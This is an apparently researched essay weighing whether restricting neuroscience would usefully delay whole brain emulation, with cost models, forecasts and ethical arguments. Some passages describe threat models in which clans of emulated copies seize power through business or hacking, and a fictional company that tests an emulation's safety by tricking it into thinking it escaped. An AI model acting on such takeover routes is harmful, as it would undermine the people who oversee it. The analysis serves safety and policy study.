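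The moratorium's wording determines how much neuroscience it would stop. Running a detailed model of a mouse brain knowingly risks creating a conscious being, so the moratorium would apply well before anyone tried to emulate a human brain. Mapping the mouse brain creates nothing that could be conscious, but in one passage Metzinger also includes research that "indirectly and knowingly" takes the risk, which might cover a laboratory that makes a map for someone else to emulate. On that reading, the ban would depend on what researchers intended, and an identical map made to study Alzheimer's disease would be legal.

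Metzinger also needs much of this neuroscience to continue. He thinks there is a duty to fund research on what suffering is, and that the resulting theory must rest on neuroscientific data. He admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be what first produces it.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of how emulations might be mistreated. In it, a fictional company moves on from animals and builds a human emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis. Once she can think coherently, the company tests whether she is safe by tricking her into believing that she has escaped. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her brain. It trains away unwanted thoughts by making her afraid whenever she has them.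 It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just come back from a holiday, so it keeps returning her to such states. By the time customers can hire her, she has experienced more than ten million subjective years.

The company does nearly all of this to make Emma safe. Bradley and Saad use her case to argue that the obvious ways to make a powerful emulation trustworthy would be gross wrongs if done to a person. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems, but add that an ethical method may well be possible.

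These wrongs all happen while Emma is running, so they support a restriction on running emulations. But many of them happen before she works properly, so a rule that protected her would have to cover the first failed attempts as well as successful emulations. Carboncopies, which promotes emulation, also treats the discarding of imperfect emulations as an open ethical problem. It holds that people must settle, before the technology matures, whether an emulation has moral status.

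Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* includes a moral reason not to set up a mechanism today that will harm a being who comes into existence tomorrow. A precursor to emulation, such as a mouse connectome, seems too remote to count as such a mechanism, because many people would have to make further decisions before anyone came to harm, and they could all decide differently.

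### Who would own the copies

Emulations, conscious or not, could also give a few people a dangerous amount of power. Bradley and Saad expect an emulation to take far more computing to develop than to deploy, so its developer would want to sell as many copies as possible. In their story, the buyers include armies and totalitarian regimes, which get special editions.

Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, describes two other routes to power. In the first, copies of one person, which she calls a clan, would start with the same aims and so could coordinate more easily than an ordinary organisation. They might take over through business or hacking. In the second, a government could save a copy of a perfectly loyal official and restart from it whenever the official's views began to drift. Dictatorships have often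 ended because the dictator died or supporters changed sides, and emulation could prevent both. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, similarly argues in its profile of whole brain emulation that digital people could lock in one set of values for a very long time because they would not age or die. In the worst case, this could produce a stable totalitarian state.

The choice of who is copied first would matter a great deal. Currently foreseen scanning methods would destroy the brain, so the candidates would be people who had died, were dying or were willing to die to be copied. There is no reason to expect these people to be especially wise, and whoever paid for the scan would choose among them.

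This is a strong argument for rules about owning and copying emulations, but a weaker one for restricting neuroscience. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) argues that protecting emulated minds depends mostly on how institutions are designed, and that competing institutions would protect them better than a monopoly. Restricting research could help create a monopoly if it stopped universities but left one military programme running. Delay reduces the danger only if the restriction also applies to the developers people fear most.

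### The case for emulation first

Salamon sees these dangers but thinks the world's chances are probably better with emulation than with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning designed AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. AGI could also be copied and sped up, and it might improve itself. It could have a far wider range of goals than humans do, and she thinks most ways of reshaping the world on such a large scale would kill everyone. An emulation starts out with human values, and people already know roughly what humans are like, so they could design many of the safeguards before the technology existed.

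She argues that emulation could give researchers more time to make AGI safe. When the United States built the atomic bomb, it was about four years ahead of the next country. If the leader in a race to AGI had the same lead and reached emulation first, emulated researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would have 4,000 years of thinking time to work on safety. They would also speed up whenever computers did, so new hardware would not make it harder for them to keep track of the AI programs they were testing.

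A leader who wanted to conquer everyone else would have the same 4,000 years, so Salamon's argument for safety is also about concentrated power and depends on who is ahead.

80,000 Hours adds that emulation should give more warning than other AI, because researchers will very likely emulate simple animals such as worms before they can emulate people. So far this seems right, since no one has yet convincingly emulated a worm. 80,000 Hours is less sure that an emulation would keep its human motives in such a strange environment, and notes that human motives include selfishness and cruelty. It strongly favours working on emulation only if other AI is very dangerous and the work makes it substantially more likely that emulation comes first.

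Salamon is least confident about that second condition. Progress in computing hardware is hard to speed up deliberately. Funders could pay for more brain imaging and computational neuroscience, but these also help people build AI that resembles a brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues more bluntly that a finished human emulation would be very helpful, but partial progress towards one would mostly speed up AI.

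People also want emulation for reasons unrelated to AI. Schons argues in his essay for Asimov Press that a brain model would be as easy to manipulate as any other program while keeping the biology of a real nervous system, and that no other way of studying disease or consciousness offers both. Some people hope an emulation might let them go on living after their body dies. For them, a serious objection to delay is that people who die in the meantime lose that chance. This objection depends on a copy of a person being that person, or close enough to matter. Someone who thinks the scan kills the original and creates a stranger with the same memories will not share it.

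### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom's main reply to the case for emulation first is that emulation might not remove the danger from designed AI. Emulations may be less capable than the best designed systems, so someone would probably go on to build those as well. The world would then have to survive the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of AI. 80,000 Hours adapts this argument from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

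A little arithmetic shows what is in dispute. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if designed AI arrives in a world without emulations. Let e be the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, and b the chance when designed AI arrives after them. Emulation first is safer only if:

e + (1 − e) × b < a

Suppose a is 30% and e is 10%. Then b must be below about 22%, so emulations would have to cut the danger from AI by more than a quarter to break even. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured a, b or e.

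Salamon accepts Bostrom's premise. She says emulation is not a stable state, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than human ones. But she and Bostrom disagree about the size of b. Salamon expects it to be small because the emulations would have so much time to prepare, so her case depends heavily on how fast they could run.

### Too late and too expensive to matter

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by LessWrong user djbinder, concludes that emulation will probably not arrive in time to help with AI and would not help much if it did.

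On timing, djbinder starts from Schons's guess that the first human emulation model will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years. Djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. AGI could then speed up the remaining work on emulation, but not indefinitely, because some of it is physical:

- Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, partly because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
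- Testing the method on at least one mouse would take another 2 to 4 months.
- Scanning a human brain would also take 2 to 4 months, with a huge number of microscopes working in parallel.

Djbinder puts the total at about six months if nearly everything goes right, and thinks that more than a year is more realistic.

The cost estimates are just as discouraging. One emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor widely used for AI. At the central estimate of 20,000, and $2 per processor per hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run. It could think up to about five times as fast as a person, so an hour's worth of human thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. All the world's AI processors at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations if they did nothing else.

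The model's speed is limited because its processors must stay in step. The model updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and no processor can begin the next update until all of them have finished. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each update, and the neuron calculations alone take about 11. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is not enough.

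If this is right, it undermines both Baum's and Salamon's arguments. At five times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead would provide 20 years of thinking time instead of 4,000. A few thousand emulations at $40,000 an hour would not displace humanity, and Emma's ordeal would also be unaffordable.

But these are today's prices for a technology that may be decades away. Memory determines the number of processors needed, and the H100 holds only 80 gigabytes. The same emulation would fit on about 5,600 of the 288-gigabyte processors already on sale in 2025, though each costs more to rent. If the cost of running an emulation halved every two years, it would match the professional's wage in 11 to 15 years, before the late 2040s. So emulations might well undercut human workers by the time they arrived. They would still struggle to compete with designed AI, which would also benefit from cheaper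 hardware. djbinder's argument against using emulations for intellectual work relies mostly on that comparison with AI.

Djbinder also estimates what it would be worth to spend $100 million on emulation before AGI arrives. The money would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. This matters only if governments have halted AI development and the halt is in danger of collapsing before emulations are ready. The estimate multiplies four guesses:

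- a 0.3% chance that the extra time makes the difference
- a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all
- a 10% chance that governments could agree on a halt, given that emulations are useful
- a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of existential catastrophe if everything works

The estimated reduction in risk is 0.0003 percentage points. Djbinder calls the calculation very stylised and produced many of the cost estimates with the help of the AI model Claude, so only the rough size of the result deserves much weight. But even a benefit ten times larger would be tiny. The same reasoning suggests that withholding $100 million from emulation would delay it by only about nine days.

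The memo sets aside whether emulations would have moral status and whether they could do harm after AGI arrives, so it does not answer Sandberg, Metzinger, or Bradley and Saad. If AGI could finish the science of emulation in a year or so, restricting neuroscience today would do little to protect emulations, but a law on how people may treat them could still help substantially.

### Which beliefs favour delay

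The more likely emulations are to be conscious, the stronger Metzinger's case for delay becomes and the weaker Baum's, because Baum most fears a world of emulations that feel nothing. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Chomanski discusses the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's doubts that emulations would be conscious, while Bradley and Saad imagine a future science that strongly suggests they would be. Someone who is very unsure has some reason to worry about both outcomes, and so perhaps has the most to gain from waiting, provided that research on consciousness continues.

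If emulations are conscious, the case for delay depends on how people would treat them. A person who expects decent laws and careful developers might see emulation as a way to create many good lives. Even that would not satisfy Metzinger, who thinks preventing suffering matters more than adding happiness. Someone who expects something like Emma's company should want a delay, but only if the law is likely to improve in the meantime.

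The last belief is about what would arrive instead of emulation. Someone who thinks emulation could arrive before designed AI, and would be safer, should want it sooner. Someone who expects AGI within ten years has little reason to care when the first human connectome is finished, though they may care a great deal about the rules for running one. Delay looks most valuable if governments stop advanced AI development but leave emulation unrestricted, as in Bradley and Saad's story. Emulation would then be the main route to a machine with human abilities, and it would run on hardware that had been getting cheaper for decades.

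## How much delay a restriction would buy

A restriction on neuroscience delays emulation only if it slows the line of research that would otherwise finish last. Nobody knows which line that is. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned his guesses about this into a simple computer model. Some of its inputs are now badly out of date, but its structure still offers a clear way to estimate how long a restriction could delay emulation.

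### Sandberg's model

A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to show how often each result comes up. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In each of them, emulation arrives at the latest of three dates:

T = max(H, S, N)

H is the year when some project can afford enough computing hardware to run one human emulation at normal speed. S is the year when someone can scan a whole human brain in enough detail. N is the year when neuroscientists understand enough to turn that scan into a working model.

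To get H, Sandberg picked a level of biological detail, which determines how much computing power an emulation needs, and a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion. He then fitted a curve to past computing prices and extended it until it levelled off. S and N both count from the year when brain scanning turns from small exploratory samples into an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. He placed that year anywhere in the 30 years after 2014. He gave scanning about ten years from then, roughly as long as sequencing the human genome took. He gave neuroscience a much wider spread, because nobody can estimate how long a problem will take without knowing what kind of problem it is.

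Emulation arrived in 80% of the scenarios. In the rest, computers stopped improving before they became powerful enough. Where emulation did arrive, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These shares depend heavily on how the model projects computing prices. When Sandberg used an older set of prices, hardware came last in only 32% of cases, and emulation never arrived in 51% of scenarios. When he replaced the levelling curve with plain exponential growth, hardware was generally last and the median date moved to 2115. Removing the ceiling on computing power delayed emulation by half a century because the exponential curve follows the slow long-term trend in prices and misses the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg advised taking the predictions with "a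 great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses.

### What delaying one input achieves

Suppose a restriction delays scanning by d years. If scanning would have come last, emulation arrives d years later. If something else would have come last, scanning had some slack, and the restriction has no effect until it has used that slack up. In any single scenario:

delay to emulation = max(0, d − slack)

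The slack is the time between when scanning would have been ready and when emulation would have arrived without the restriction. Let d be the number of years the restriction delays scanning, and let p be the chance that scanning comes last and so has no slack. On average, the restriction delays emulation by at least p × d years and at most d years.

Scanning came last in 8% of Sandberg's cases, so delaying it alone by ten years would delay emulation by at least 0.8 years on average. Delaying the shared start of scanning and neuroscience by ten years would delay emulation by at least 4.3 years, because one of them came last in 43% of cases. The true figures would be somewhat higher, since scanning must sometimes have missed being last by only a few years, but Sandberg did not report those gaps.

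An invented example shows how the slack works. Suppose hardware would be ready in 2050, scanning in 2045 and neuroscience in 2060.

| Restriction | Scanning ready | Neuroscience ready | Emulation arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2045 | 2060 | 2060 | – |
| Scanning delayed 10 years | 2055 | 2060 | 2060 | 0 years |
| Scanning delayed 20 years | 2065 | 2060 | 2065 | 5 years |
| Neuroscience delayed 10 years | 2045 | 2070 | 2070 | 10 years |

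Short restrictions on scanning therefore produce little delay relative to their drawbacks. At Sandberg's 8%, delaying scanning by one year would delay emulation by about a month on average. Each further year would add at least as much delay as the one before, because scanning would become the bottleneck in more scenarios. Once a restriction on anything essential to emulation has lasted long enough, each additional year delays emulation by a full year, but the people who impose it have to maintain it for decades and accept its drawbacks from the start.

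The calculation treats the lines of research as separate, but they affect each other. Sandberg notes that good scans would probably speed up neuroscience, and that progress in neuroscience would probably speed up scanning. In the example, neuroscientists might have finished by 2060 only because they had fifteen years to study the maps. A ten-year delay to scanning could then push neuroscience back to 2070, and the restriction that caused no delay in the table would delay emulation by ten years. The case for restricting connectomics relies heavily on this kind of dependence.

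Cutting funding for one line of research could also make emulation arrive sooner. If a funder stops paying for brain maps and gives the same money to people who measure how synapses behave, it may speed up the research that would have finished last.

### Which input comes last now

Computing has changed the most since 2014. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo by djbinder, puts the computing cost at $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year, which is within Sandberg's range of budgets. If the estimate is right, a well-funded project could already meet his hardware condition.

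The estimate depends on efficient software. Most neurons are silent most of the time, so a program can do much less work by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. A simpler program that updated every synapse 10,000 times a second would need 400,000 to a million processors instead of about 20,000, and would cost $7 billion to $17.5 billion a year. Emulation might also require far more biological detail. Sandberg found emulation unlikely to be feasible at all if modellers had to track the brain's proteins. Hardware could therefore still come last, but 56% looks too high.

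Most of the difference should probably go to neuroscience. Zanichelli and colleagues describe today's brain models as severely short of data, but "data" covers two of Sandberg's inputs. A wiring map counts as scanning, while measurements of how neurons respond and change count as neuroscience. In mammals, the maps are likely to be ready before the measurements. The last row of this table illustrates how the shares might look today, but nobody has estimated them.

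| | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last | Least bought by 10 years off scanning | Least bought by 10 years off both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's main run | 56% | 8% | 35% | 0.8 years | 4.3 years |
| Older computing prices | 32% | 17% | 51% | 1.7 years | 6.8 years |
| Illustration for today | 10% | 20% | 70% | 2 years | 9 years |

If data is the bottleneck, restricting research delays emulation more than it did in Sandberg's main run, provided the restriction covers the right data. Limits on mapping alone still cause little delay.

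It may be too late to postpone the shared start for the mouse. According to Asimov Press, the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. This looks like the shift to industrial scanning that Sandberg had in mind. Nobody has started a similar programme for a whole human brain at that resolution.

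Within neuroscience, djbinder thinks the biggest unknown is how neurons and synapses change over hours and days. Without the rules governing these changes, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories. Researchers cannot follow individual synapses through a whole living brain for days, because the microscopes that are sharp enough destroy the tissue.

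One way around this is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and destroy them at set times to read their molecular state. Djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many an emulation would need. Almost nobody is working on the problem, so if it turns out to be the bottleneck, a restriction would have to stop future projects from starting. Those projects would look like ordinary research on memory.

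### Forecasts of arrival

The best evidence of what neuroscientists expect is a 2024 survey of 312 of them, reported in *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025). The median respondent expected an emulation of the worm *C. elegans* by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. For a human emulation, the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200.

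The 2125 date is approximate. Respondents chose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 to 2150, so anyone with a date between about 2110 and 2137 in mind would have picked 2125. Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference attendees whom the survey reached responded, but the invitation did not mention emulation, so emulation enthusiasts had no special reason to take part.

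The same survey offers some support for weighting neuroscience so heavily. Respondents gave a median 40% chance that someone could in theory emulate an animal from its preserved brain, using recordings from other members of its species. The median rose to 62% if recordings from that same animal were also available. Respondents evidently think a living brain's activity contains information that its structure does not reveal.

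Other forecasts are much earlier. In an essay for Asimov Press, Schons guesses the late 2040s, assuming that someone first emulates a brain of under a million neurons and then, in the 2030s, a mouse brain. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan that its proposer thinks might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Saad (2025) says only that detailed human emulations may not be feasible for decades.

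Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a human emulation. Schons expects the first one to be generic, built from many people's data and without any particular person's memories. The survey asked about an emulation whose behaviour no one could distinguish from that of the brain it copied, which is much harder to achieve.

The forecasts differ by more than 80 years, so nobody could tell afterwards whether a ten-year restriction had delayed emulation. How much a restriction today could achieve also depends on how far away emulation is. If human emulation is twenty years away, researchers will probably build on current microscopes and brain maps to achieve it. If it is a century away, scientists will have replaced most of today's tools long before then, and losing a few years of work on them might make almost no difference.

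### When only part of the world stops

No restriction is likely to reach every laboratory. Suppose a line of research would take W more years at today's pace. If a share s of the effort stops, and better tools multiply everyone's productivity by m, it takes:

W / (m × (1 − s)) years

If ten years of work remain and a restriction stops half the world's effort, the work will take twenty years, a delay of ten. If laboratories elsewhere replace half of the lost effort, only a quarter is missing, so the work takes 13.3 years and the delay falls to 3.3. How much these laboratories replace will depend on which countries decline to join the restriction.

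If AI tools double productivity, the restriction still delays emulation by five years, half as long as it would without the tools. The half of the field that carries on finishes in ten years, the same time the whole field would have taken without the tools. Without the restriction, the whole field would have used the tools and finished in five years.

A temporary restriction would delay emulation less. Halting half the world's scanning effort for ten years would set scanning back five years, assuming at least five years of scanning work remained. Multiplying those five years by Sandberg's 8% gives a minimum delay to emulation of about five months, while the illustrative 20% gives a minimum of one year.

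Progress is not proportional to effort. Laboratories duplicate one another's work, so losing half of them may reduce progress by much less than half. But a restriction that covered the few facilities with the fastest microscopes could reduce it by more.

### How far AI shortens the work

The clearest gains so far are in tracing and proofreading neurons. According to Asimov Press, Google's PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. A large mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours or more to proofread, and an 80-fold reduction would cut 40 hours to half an hour.

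An 80-fold gain in one step speeds up the whole project by less than that. If tracing became instant, Wellcome's 17-year plan for a mouse connectome would still need its five years of imaging, so it would be at most 3.4 times as fast. Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply across the whole process of emulation, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps, and chemistry and physics limit how fast many of them can go.

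This makes microscopes, tissue and animals better targets for a restriction than human proofreading, because they take up space and leave records. A limit on human proofreading would soon be worthless, since software is taking over the work and is very hard to recall after its release.

But the time that imaging takes depends largely on money. Djbinder estimates that about 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, with 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff and $1 billion to $2 billion of microscope parts. The estimate assumes microscopes that combine LICONN's detail with much faster optics. If someone builds them, a government or company could make up many of the years it lost to a restriction by buying more microscopes.

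AI that could do the science itself would reduce the delay from a restriction much further. Djbinder guesses that everything the emulation field achieves before AGI will shorten the remaining work by about two months if AGI arrives in ten years, and three months if it takes twenty. On these numbers, a complete worldwide halt to emulation research for the next decade would delay emulation by about two months. The guesses are rough, and they cover spending on emulation itself rather than all of neuroscience. If AGI never arrives, or governments prevent it, the ordinary calculation of delay applies.

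### More computers at the end of the wait

Computers keep improving while a restriction holds back neuroscience. Sandberg measured the effect with a quantity he called overshoot, the number of emulations that $1 million could run when emulation first works. He chose $1 million because an emulation costing about that much would be roughly competitive with a human worker.

When hardware is the last requirement met in Sandberg's model, overshoot is between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford a single emulation, at $1 million to $1 billion. When research comes last, computers are already powerful enough, and overshoot can be enormous. The densest cluster of these cases lay below 1,000, but a quarter of them reached several billion, and a tenth reached 10^16. The extremes occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes very late. Sandberg was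 unsure how seriously to take them.

The effect of a delay on overshoot is easier to estimate than the starting level of overshoot. If the price of computing halves every two years, a delay of D years multiplies overshoot by 2^(D/2). Ten years would multiply it by 32 and twenty years by about 1,000. Any successful restriction on neuroscience would have this effect, because it delays emulation by holding back the research it depends on.

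Owners could use the extra computing power to run more emulations, or to run them faster if the calculations can be divided among more processors. Energy might limit both. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, an emulation uses far more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more electricity than the world currently produces.

A large overshoot would leave little time to adjust. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, notes that plentiful hardware makes any machine intelligence arrive faster, with less time to respond. Plentiful hardware also lets small projects compete, and these are less likely to be careful about safety.

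A restriction may also reduce the warning people get. Sandberg points out that if hardware is the bottleneck, people will see emulated animals for years before anyone has enough computing power to emulate a human. If neuroscience is the bottleneck, a breakthrough could come suddenly after years in which the field seemed to make no progress. This is a problem for anyone who shares Baum's fear of displacement, because a delay also makes the first population of emulations larger.

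### Scanning first or understanding first

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. It also suggests, more tentatively, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger, but says that this depends more on the scenario.

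Whether a larger population of emulations is an advantage or adds to the overshoot problem probably depends on whom the emulations are copied from. Sandberg warns in his model paper that if scanning is the last required technology to arrive, a few brains may become the templates for many emulations, and one clan of identical copies could then dominate. If scanning comes early, many people's scans could be waiting when emulation first works, and no single person or sponsor would have such a head start.

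On this view, limits on microscopy and limits on neuroscience could have opposite effects. In the invented example, if nothing is restricted, people have 15 years to collect scans before emulation arrives in 2060. A ten-year limit on microscopy cuts this period to five years without changing the date, which makes the world less safe. A 20-year limit delays emulation to 2065 and leaves no stock of scans. A ten-year limit on neuroscience gives people 25 years to collect scans, which is good for variety, but it delays emulation to 2070, when the same money buys 32 times as much computing power as in 2060.

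Eckersley and Sandberg's two claims both weigh against limiting microscopy, but they conflict on whether to limit neuroscience. Because Eckersley and Sandberg trust the claim about speed more, their argument also weighs against limiting neuroscience, though less clearly.

Early scanning may bring no advantage, according to djbinder's memo. Scanning destroys the brain, and a team that doesn't yet understand what matters may fail to record some crucial molecule. A large stock of early scans could then be useless, and the first working emulations would still come from the few people scanned later with better methods.

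Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that the risks of emulation, and the effect of open research on them, depend on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processors, and open research makes it safer. If processor time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise world politics, and openness may make things worse. They tentatively favour open research, which conflicts with limiting publication to delay emulation.

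Today's computing figures mostly support their claim about timing. At $40,000 an hour, $1 million would run one emulation for 25 hours, or about 0.003 emulations for a year, so if emulation arrived now, its effects would be very gradual. If the cost halves every two years, $1 million will run one emulation for a year by about 2043, six by 2048 and nearly 190 by 2058. A ten-year delay from Schons's date would therefore make emulation's early effects fast rather than slow.

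The world's total supply of AI processors is growing even faster. Under the forecast djbinder uses, that supply could run at most 900 emulations at the end of 2025 and 5,000 two years later.

The figures give less support to the fear of extremely fast emulations, because processors have to stay synchronized, and this limits an emulation's speed no matter how many processors its owner buys. Unless someone finds a different design, most of the excess computing power would be used to run more emulations rather than faster ones.

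Both fears are weak if designed AI already does most intellectual work when emulations arrive, because a sudden supply of emulated workers would then change the economy very little. The people with most reason to worry about overshoot would be those who, like Metzinger, worry about the emulations' welfare, because after a ten-year delay a careless owner could mistreat 32 times as many of them for the same money.

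## Whether partial brain emulations would speed up AI

Emulation research might speed up the development of AGI long before anyone emulates a person. If researchers discover how the brain learns, AI developers could build the same methods into their own systems. This would be a reason to restrict the research even if nobody ever finished an emulation.

The 2026 essay against emulation research makes this argument at length. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, accepts much of it but still wants someone to map whole brains. Both writers fear that AGI could wipe out humanity unless researchers first solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI aims that people would want it to have. Readers who think that danger is small will find little reason in this argument to restrict research.

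### The case against aiming at emulation

The essayist thinks a finished human emulation would be very good to have, since it would start with human values and might make itself intelligent enough to protect everyone else from AGI. The harm comes from earlier stages, when researchers can reproduce some of what makes human brains powerful but not a whole human.

In the essay, "partial brain emulation" includes even a very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron, as well as the tools for making one. AI developers could use an emulation that isn't human or even complete. For example, they could make an emulated mouse cortex many times larger and train it like any other AI system.

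The argument depends on neuroscience progressing gradually, which it does. Researchers get to small brains before large ones, and they can measure fast electrical signals far more easily than changes that take days. If a brain scanner instead yielded no data for the first 95% of its development and then yielded everything at once, there would be no partial results to use. The essayist concludes that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that a project that makes serious progress will most likely end up in that range.

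Suppose, for illustration, that partial results from an emulation project would add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and a finished emulation would reduce it by 10. The project would then be worth starting only if it had a better than one in five chance of finishing before AGI arrives.

The weakest step is the assumption that the pieces are useful separately. Researchers have had detailed electrical models of neurons since the 1950s, and mainstream AI has developed without them. AI developers haven't obviously learned anything from the fly model that predicts feeding and grooming, either. But these models mostly leave out learning, which is what the essayist worries about most. Djbinder describes nearly all current emulation work as using "frozen" connections, and suggests that most of the rules by which connections change, once worked out, should carry over from one brain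 to another. Those rules would be easy to publish and reuse, so they seem the most likely to leak.

The essayist concedes that ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon. The danger comes from projects that aim for a human emulation, because they have to solve problems that other neuroscientists can ignore. A restriction based on this argument could therefore be narrow. Stopping the few hundred people who work directly on emulation would barely delay it, but might prevent most of the spillover into AI.

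### Attempts to avoid the leak

One large, well-funded organisation could keep the project secret, doing all the work internally and sharing nothing until it had a complete emulation. The essayist considers this implausible for such a long and complicated project. Staff would leave and take their knowledge with them, and outsiders who merely learned that something was possible would be more willing to try it. Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, is also doubtful. He guesses that the world would have emulations but no other brain-like AGI for at most a couple of years.

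A team that copied the brain without learning how it works would have no insights to leak. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports a discussion of this at a Carboncopies workshop. Randal Koene, the organisation's founder, worried that emulation research might reveal the crucial insight behind superintelligent AI. He and Sandberg concluded that it need not, because researchers would have to reproduce the low-level workings of neurons but wouldn't have to understand the algorithms those neurons carry out.

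The essayist thinks this could succeed only with something like a scanner that records every atom. A real team would have to simplify, test its methods on small pieces of brain, and build models of particular cells. Even if the team avoided all of that, a method for copying a whole brain would also copy a piece of cortex, which an AI developer could then train without understanding it any better than the team did. This second reply is more convincing, because AI developers already build systems whose inner workings they cannot explain.

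Researchers cannot measure everything in a human brain, so they might use machine learning to fill in the missing parts of a model, training them until the whole model behaves correctly. Lappalainen and colleagues already did a version of this when they set parameters in their model of the fly's visual system by training it to perform a visual task.

The essayist objects that training rewards whatever works, and many learning rules that humans don't use could work. A model might match a person for 30 seconds and then diverge as its substitute rules took effect. Its developers would have a capable machine without the human values that made emulation attractive. They would also have shown AI companies how to combine brain data with training.

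Evidence from medicine suggests that small errors could matter. Djbinder notes that antidepressants change how people process emotion, that lack of sleep disrupts memory, and that changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore seem familiar but have a different personality. According to Wiley, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, raised the possibility at the 2019 workshop that removing some of an emulation's humanity might make it more capable. Competing owners would then have a reason not to correct the errors.

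Some people regard machine learning as the best route to emulation rather than a stopgap. A commenter on Byrnes's *8 examples* post proposes filling a mouse laboratory with cameras and sensors, then training a neural network to control a simulated mouse until it behaves like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. The plan requires hardly any neuroscience, and the first network need not work internally as a mouse's brain does. Much of the work would also resemble ordinary AI research, so limits on neuroscience would hardly affect it.

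A team could instead emulate only the electrical activity of neurons and leave out the slow changes by which they learn. This would avoid the most dangerous discovery, but the emulation could not learn. The essayist expects a "human" that works for only a minute to be about as useful as existing language models.

### Byrnes's case for mapping brains

Byrnes divides the brain into two kinds of region. The first includes the cortex (the large outer layer), the thalamus, the striatum and the cerebellum. He thinks these regions run large learning algorithms, which start with little knowledge and acquire knowledge and skills from experience. He also thinks the cortex has a fairly uniform design throughout.

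The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits behind innate drives such as hunger and loneliness, and they help determine what a person finds rewarding. Byrnes calls this circuitry the "Steering Subsystem". The cortex resembles an AI's learning algorithm, and the steering circuits resemble the reward signal that the algorithm learns from.

He wants scientists to understand the steering circuits before the cortex, ideally long before. If they understood the cortex first, people could build AI that learned as well as a human without knowing how to make it care about anyone. He thinks neuroscience is heading that way, because nearly all the researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions.

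Byrnes thinks a connectome would help much more with the steering circuits, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, than with the cortex. A map of the cortex would mainly show what one animal has learned, just as a trained AI system's parameters reveal little about the method that trained it. Neuroscientists have also already studied the cortex for decades, in tens of thousands of papers. The hypothalamus and brainstem are less uniform. Byrnes describes a few thousand groups of neurons there, each with its own job, and says specialist laboratories carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 2,000 groups would take two centuries. A map would help researchers decide which groups to study first, though it would not explain what each group does.

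One of Byrnes's own examples shows that a wiring map alone can miss part of how neurons communicate. When a mother nurses, oxytocin neurons in her hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of oxytocin, which makes milk flow. Researchers took about twenty years to explain how these neurons coordinate, according to *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. They communicate partly by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals spread through the tissue without crossing synapses. Byrnes accepts that maps would be more useful if they also showed which chemicals and receptors each neuron has, and newer methods that stain proteins could supply some of that information.

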